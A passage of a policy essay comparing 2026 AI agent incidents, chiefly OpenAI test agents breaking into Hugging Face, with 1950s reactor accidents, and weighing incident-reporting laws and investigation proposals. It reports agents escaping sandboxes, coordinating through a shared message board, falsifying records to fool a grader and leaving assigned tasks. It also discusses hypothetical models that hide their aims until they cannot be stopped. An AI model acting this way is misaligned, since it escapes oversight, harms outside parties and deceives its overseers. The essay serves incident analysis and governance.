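Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own report partly supports this, especially its account of 27 June and 5 July. It is less clear that anyone could have foreseen that hundreds of agents would work together against another company. OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The incidents at Anthropic show that the problem is not confined to OpenAI, but a court can still have reason to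 act on a problem the whole industry shares. No court has yet tested the allegations.

OpenAI published far more about this attack than the law clearly required, and its openness has made Bonta's case easier to argue. If companies conclude from the suit that detailed reports invite lawsuits, they may publish less about future incidents unless the law requires it.

### Duties to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act all require AI developers to report certain incidents.

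| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code sets at 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
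| Publication | Anonymous yearly summary, from 2027 | Yearly report by the office | No general publication |

New York's law therefore did not apply to any incident in 2026. California's did apply to OpenAI, but it lists only four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Two of them require a death or bodily injury. Another requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach meets none of these conditions.

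The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

The breach arguably qualified. The agents got past OpenAI's controls and falsified some records of their actions, and ExploitGym tests the ability to attack software, not the willingness to deceive. But OpenAI found that the agents were trying to fool an automatic grader, and it found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. The company could also argue that stealing benchmark files falls far short of a catastrophe. If the duty applied and the 15 days began on 20 July, when OpenAI found the link, the company had to report by 4 August.

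The European position is no clearer. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits the attack better. But the reporting duty concerns powerful general-purpose models that a company places on the European market, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, was also involved, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

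Public sources do not establish that any company reported a 2026 incident under either law. In its account of its response, OpenAI describes its contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog and its outside advisers, but mentions no report to California or the European Commission. It may still have made one. California exempts such reports from its public records law, and the state's yearly summary will not name companies, so the public might never learn of a report.

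The laws also barely cover the events that would have been most useful to know about early. On 27 June and 5 July, agents under test went beyond their limits, but OpenAI found no injury and no serious damage outside the company. OpenAI could lawfully have kept both incidents secret unless a regulator read the clause on deception very broadly.

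## Whether AI incidents can serve as the reactor accidents did

Nine days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the White House to investigate with independent auditors. "We could not have asked for a clearer warning shot," the groups wrote, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*. The newsletter The Option Space describes a warning shot as an event serious enough to draw attention to future risks but short of a global catastrophe. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action. The four reactor accidents had mixed success by that standard, and people disagree about whether AI incidents can do as well.

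### What an incident can teach

Reviewers of a new technology can test only for the problems they think of, and incidents reveal others. Before July 2026, many people had imagined an AI agent cheating on a test or escaping from a sandbox, but probably few had imagined about 1,200 agents turning a service for installing software into a message board. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government to collect AI incident reports, partly as early warnings of larger harms.

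An incident can also give regulators something specific to forbid, whereas forecasts about superintelligent AI rarely lead to rules that an inspector can check. After SL-1, the AEC could promise that no new reactor would become critical because one rod moved, and anyone with the design data could check whether a reactor complied. The Hugging Face breach supports rules that are almost as definite. For example, if agents under test seize control of a shared system, a regulator could forbid the company to restart the test until someone has explained why the agents did it. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July without such an explanation.

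Incidents may also persuade people when forecasts do not. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, writes that policymakers had often treated autonomous hacking as a future concern, but now had to ask whether existing oversight was adequate for systems that could already do it. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, House members introduced two bills on advanced AI. CFO Dive reported that the sponsors of one, the AI Kill Switch Act, said the danger was "no longer theoretical".

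Other politicians were less impressed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in mid-September President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubt that even a large shock would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, they call the idea that such a shock would bring the world to its senses "a fantasy" and say they think humanity might respond as it did to COVID.

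*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such failures happen because people experience a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what it might be warning them about. This is a reason to prepare, and it has some historical support. The Option Space looked at past international agreements and concluded that warnings do not readily produce them, but that it helps if governments' interests already align and a solution is ready. The British licensing law of 1959 fits this pattern, although it was a national measure. Britain needed such a law for its commercial reactors anyway, so the government could announce one four months after the Windscale fire.

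*Warning shots*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that nobody should hope for a disaster because none is necessary. It says that politicians could usually wait for other kinds of disaster to happen before acting, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too, and they will act once they realize this. The post compares AI with nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. However, governments responded by building the weapons, which makes the comparison less reassuring. A reader of the post objected that people usually change such beliefs after a visceral experience, and suggested that vivid fictional scenarios might have the same effect without a real disaster.

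### Blaming the test

The easiest way to dismiss an incident is to say that somebody set up the test badly. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga says Anthropic mainly blamed its incidents on operational failures and on the software around its models. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. If the models believed those instructions, they thought they were attacking practice targets, and the break-ins are stronger evidence about Anthropic's test management than about its models.

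Some of the industry's critics also say the fault lies outside the model. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that words like "rogue" disguise ordinary failures of management. They see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled its agents. They warn that starting an investigation from the model's behaviour could help the company defend itself. They are right that OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests. But if mismanagement at OpenAI were the whole explanation, a better-run company would have little to learn from the breach.

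The reactor accidents also happened in odd circumstances. NRX failed during an experiment with temporary hoses, EBR-I during a test with safety devices disconnected, and SL-1 during maintenance. Those circumstances help explain why each reactor failed when it did, but the accidents still revealed lasting faults, such as fuel rods that bowed and a central control rod that was far too powerful. Similarly, an open network connection explains how an agent got out, but not why it tried to. OpenAI itself traced the attempt to training that had rewarded cheating.

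One way to separate the two explanations is to repair the setup and see whether the behaviour returns. OpenAI's agents reached the internet again less than two days after the company had repaired the weaknesses it knew about. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Without having to break into anything, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The harm was trivial, but as in the OpenAI case, the model left its assigned task to get around an obstacle.

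### Evidence in the company's hands

Nguyen and colleagues write that nearly everything known about the breach comes from four sources: OpenAI's report, the report by METR and Redwood, a blog post by Hugging Face and a conference briefing by OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI produced two of these and decided what METR could see. Only Hugging Face worked mainly from its own records.

The owners of the wrecked reactors investigated themselves too, and they mostly got the physics right. But much of their evidence was physical. SL-1's central rod was jammed at 20 inches, and any investigator who opened the vessel would have found it there. An AI system's log contains only what someone set the system to record, agents may have altered it, and a company can choose which parts to hand over. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what an investigator is likely to need: activity logs, documentation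 of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. METR received many of the logs but could not run the research model.

A victim's records can provide a partial check on a company's account of an incident. Hugging Face's servers recorded what the agents did there, and OpenAI did not control those records. If an incident stays inside a company, as those of 27 June and 5 July largely did, there are no such independent records. The executive writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party.

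Companies also need to notice an incident before they can preserve the evidence. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, and the company did not detect it for 72 days. By the same executive's count, OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion into its systems 84 days after it happened. Most of these problems would remain even if every company were honest. A legal duty to keep records and hand them over would help with several of them, though not with slow detection.

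### Models that are soon gone

OpenAI stopped using the research model 12 days after the attack ended, and METR's report came out a month later. Someone who doubts the value of incidents can reasonably argue that investigators will always be studying the previous model. Reactors changed more slowly. NRX was still the same reactor when it got its new shut-off rods, three and a half years after its accident.

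Many of the lessons, however, concern practices that outlast any one model, such as how a company rewards agents in training, isolates its tests and instructs its on-call staff. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic reviewed its past cyber evaluations after learning of the breach at Hugging Face. It found three break-ins of its own, disclosed them within nine days of OpenAI's announcement, and encouraged other companies to do similar reviews. That is fast for a lesson to spread between competitors. Argonne, by contrast, had an accident in 1952 when someone pulled out a control rod by hand, and it later designed SL-1, where the same action caused the 1961 accident.

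AI models also have an advantage over reactors as objects of study, because investigators can run an incident again. They need the test environment and the model's weights, the numbers that training has produced. A single repeat may show nothing, since an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions, a difficulty noted in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Many repeats are more informative. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

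1 − 0.999^n

which reaches 95 percent at about 3,000 runs. That is a practical number for a company that had some 1,200 agents exchanging messages in one set of tests. Nobody could have blown up SL-1 3,000 times.

This works only if the company keeps the model and the model does not behave differently when it recognizes a test.

### A system that waits

Unlike a control rod, a sufficiently capable AI system might behave better when an inspector is present. Suppose it has aims that its developers would reject, and can predict that they would retrain it or shut it down if they found out. It then has a reason to behave well until nobody can stop it. Its first visible failure would be irreversible, so there would be no small accident to learn from. The post in The Real AI makes the more modest claim that a single AI incident could kill everyone and that nothing guarantees a warning beforehand.

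This possibility also changes what a lack of incidents means. A drop in reported precursors at reactors from one decade to the next is some evidence that reactors have become safer, but if AI companies report fewer incidents, their models may have become either safer or better at hiding. A year without incidents is consistent with both a safe model and a dangerous one that is waiting to act.

The usual reply is that deception takes skill, and that models will probably try it before they are good at it. *Preparing for a warning shot*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that slow or uneven progress would create more chances for visible failures before any total loss of control. The agents of 2026, for example, made small, obvious attempts to falsify records. They also left thousands of messages for investigators to read, whereas an agent with a patient plan would have left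 less evidence.

This reply holds as long as models remain clumsy, and nobody knows how long that will be. Developers may shorten that time, because training away the deception they catch may leave only deception they can't detect. An incident can therefore show that a model is dangerous, but the absence of incidents is poor evidence that it is safe. The clumsy incidents are worth studying closely while they still occur, since later deception may go unnoticed.

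### Reactors and AI models compared

| | Reactors, 1952–1961 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Known physics links reactivity to power | No comparable theory links training to behaviour |
| Location | Mostly remote government sites | Test systems with routes to the internet |
| Evidence | Wreckage, chart recordings, witnesses | Logs, transcripts and sometimes the model itself |
| Time between designs | Years | Months |
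| Authority | AEC review from 1947, licensing after 1954 | Mostly voluntary commitments |

The difference in theory matters most for extrapolation. General Electric could work back from SL-1's damaged fuel plates to a period of four milliseconds, and from there to the reactivity the rod had added. The same equations apply to a reactor a thousand times larger. Nobody can calculate from the Hugging Face breach what a more capable model would do with the same instructions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents nascent and warns that collecting reports does not by itself produce learning. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that public databases of AI incidents lack the investigators that aviation has. Analysts of the Browns Ferry fire knew what every pump and valve was for, yet their estimates of how close it came to core damage differed more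 than a hundredfold. An estimate of how close the Hugging Face breach came to a catastrophe would be little more than a guess.

Physics explained less about the people around the reactors than about the reactors themselves. No equation predicted that a supervisor at NRX would ask for the wrong button or that a man at SL-1 would lift a rod 20 inches. Reactor reviewers had to learn about part of the system from experience, and reviewers of AI will have to learn about a larger part that way.

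Safety calculations for reactors also depend on protective systems failing independently, which is a doubtful assumption for agents that look for weaknesses. Suppose each agent has only a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If 1,200 agents search separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1,200 = 0.70

and that agent can then tell the others. A jammed shut-off rod does not teach its neighbours to jam. A company that tests its sandbox against one agent at a time may therefore have far too much confidence in it.

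The AEC chose Idaho so that an unexpected accident would harm few people. OpenAI relied on software to isolate its agents, and once they got through it, no physical distance protected anyone else. The nearest equivalent to Idaho is a set of computers with no connection to outside networks, which would make some realistic tests harder to run. Remote sites can also make accidents easier to conceal. The AEC kept EBR-I's meltdown out of the news for more than four months. Hugging Face announced the attack on its servers three days after it ended, because it was the victim and did not need anyone's permission.

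The AEC had authority over permits, so its reviewers could raise a recent accident with the next company that applied. AI companies do not apply to anyone for permission to train a model. The White House moved a little closer to a binding rule in October, when its new Super Intelligence Force called incident reporting a national security duty and not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement mentioned no sanctions or way to monitor compliance. The essay *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently later. The AEC did something similar, perhaps unintentionally, since it had expert reviewers seven years before it had private reactors to license.

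### The Hugging Face breach as a warning

A small reactor accident was most useful as a warning if it shared a mechanism with a larger one, the evidence survived, and the facts reached people who could use them. An independent investigation helped when management was at fault. Someone also had to have the power and the will to make changes.

The events of May, June and early July 2026 shared a mechanism with the breach that followed, since agents used the same message board and attacked the same internal service. It is unknown whether the breach shares a mechanism with some larger future catastrophe. Agents that exceed their authority, cooperate without permission and tamper with records would be dangerous in many imaginable disasters. But reviewers in 1961 could also have made a plausible list of dangers from the accidents they had seen, and it would have given too little weight to decay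 heat.

Evidence from 7 to 13 July survived well in OpenAI's transcripts and Hugging Face's records. Outsiders have seen much less evidence from the weeks before.

Disclosure failed before the breach, even inside OpenAI, and worked afterwards. Other companies also had no reliable way to learn of the early signs. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) describes an agreement under which several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, share information about vulnerabilities, unauthorized access to models and dangerous capabilities. A model that exceeds its instructions does not clearly fit any of those categories. OpenAI made the breach public on 21 July, and Anthropic acted on the news within days.

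The breach only partly meets the condition of independent investigation. METR and Redwood had no stake in OpenAI's account of the agents, but their agreement excluded the quality of the company's safeguards and of its own investigation, where independence would have been most valuable. Government inquiries may fill the gap. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a group of states, as well as separate ones in Alabama, California, Florida and Montana. These investigators have legal powers that METR lacked, but few are likely to have its technical experience.

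OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any time but was not willing to until after the breach. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls this kind of failure "normalization of deviance", in which warnings come, nothing terrible follows, and people with reasons to ignore the warnings do so. The Fermi reactor's operators did much the same with unusual temperatures in 1966. No regulator had clear authority to order OpenAI to change its tests, so after the breach this condition was met only inside the company.

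### A weak precedent

There is a good objection to using the reactor accidents as a standard, as this section has done so far. Governments withheld much of what they knew about Windscale and EBR-I. Of nine American requirements that might be credited to the accidents, only two have even a partly documented link to them, and the accidents did not prevent Three Mile Island. They therefore do not show that small accidents make a technology safe.

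The objection also weakens the case against using AI incidents as warnings, because it lowers the standard they have to meet. METR and Hugging Face published within weeks what a 1950s government might have kept secret. Regulators learned useful lessons from the reactor accidents even though they were imperfect evidence. SL-1 led to a clear promise about control rods, and EBR-I changed the questions that the Fermi reactor's builders had to answer.

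The responses of 2026 will be hard to trace too. The AI Kill Switch Act has a documented link to the breach, which its sponsors cited. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop ways to discover and control agents, also has a documented link. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces the FRONTIER Act to a discussion draft released on 4 June, more than a month before the attack. The breach may have helped that bill's chances, but a historian might easily mistake it for the bill's origin, because the bill reached Congress on the same day as the Kill Switch Act.

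### Proposals for investigation and disclosure

Several proposals are modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a similar federal body for serious AI incidents, with the power to compel documents and testimony and with staff who could examine the systems involved. They observed that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*.

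ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to create a five-member board that could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings. DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026) reported in November that members of both parties were backing a review board.

Other proposals focus on reporting. In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September, Zaheed Kara recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. He also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and rules on which data companies must keep. He notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify the European authorities,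 but European rules did not require an independent investigation.

On 16 October, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. They define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies also ask companies to preserve model weights and test environments for investigators, and to check that containment works before restarting agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

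| Proposal | What it would probably have changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| NTSB-style body (Arnold and Llerena) | Investigators could have demanded OpenAI's records from May onwards and examined the research model |
| Markey's board | Much the same, if Hugging Face counted as important enough; the bill emphasizes federal systems and critical infrastructure |
| GovAI's reporting rules | OpenAI would have had to report the events of 27 June and 5 July |
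| NIST practices, if followed | OpenAI would have checked its containment before the restart of 7 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Little change in OpenAI's ability to stop its agents, but a duty to report and to preserve records |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports and outside reviews; suspension only for an "imminent catastrophic risk" |

An investigation board would probably not have prevented the breach, because investigators arrive after something has gone wrong. Reports of near misses might have, if they were due soon enough. California allows 15 days for most reports, so if its law had covered near misses, OpenAI's report on the events of 27 June would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, that report would have been due by 30 June, and another on the loss of the shared service by 8 July. Neither state could simply have ordered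 the tests to stop, but a question from an official about the message board might have made OpenAI's managers look at it.

A law can also miss incidents if its scope is too narrow. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) places frontier AI beside civil nuclear power and aviation as a "security-critical" sector and proposes mandatory reporting of incidents after deployment. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never deployed, so such a rule could have missed the year's best-documented incident. SL-1 went uninspected for a similar reason, because the AEC's inspectors had to visit only licensed reactors.

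A board that can only recommend needs someone else to act. The NTSB complained in the summer of 2026 that Congress had left for its August recess without a final bill on aviation safety, although the board had provided "a clear roadmap" for preventing another midair collision. Markey's board would have no regulatory power either. One advantage is that it would have no approvals of its own to defend. The AEC's investigators had to criticize their own employer. Curtis Nelson's board did so, but investigators in that position can't be relied on to do the same.

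The hardest disagreement is about punishment. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school fears that companies will hide their problems if a report automatically leads to penalties or shutdowns (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). Hoefer points out that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as it is to an engineer. Kara suggests trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and frankly. But Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to begin with management's decisions, and a generous safe harbour could shield those decisions.

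Aviation has a workable compromise. In American lawsuits for damages, both sides can use the facts NTSB investigators collected about an accident as evidence, but not the agency's conclusions.
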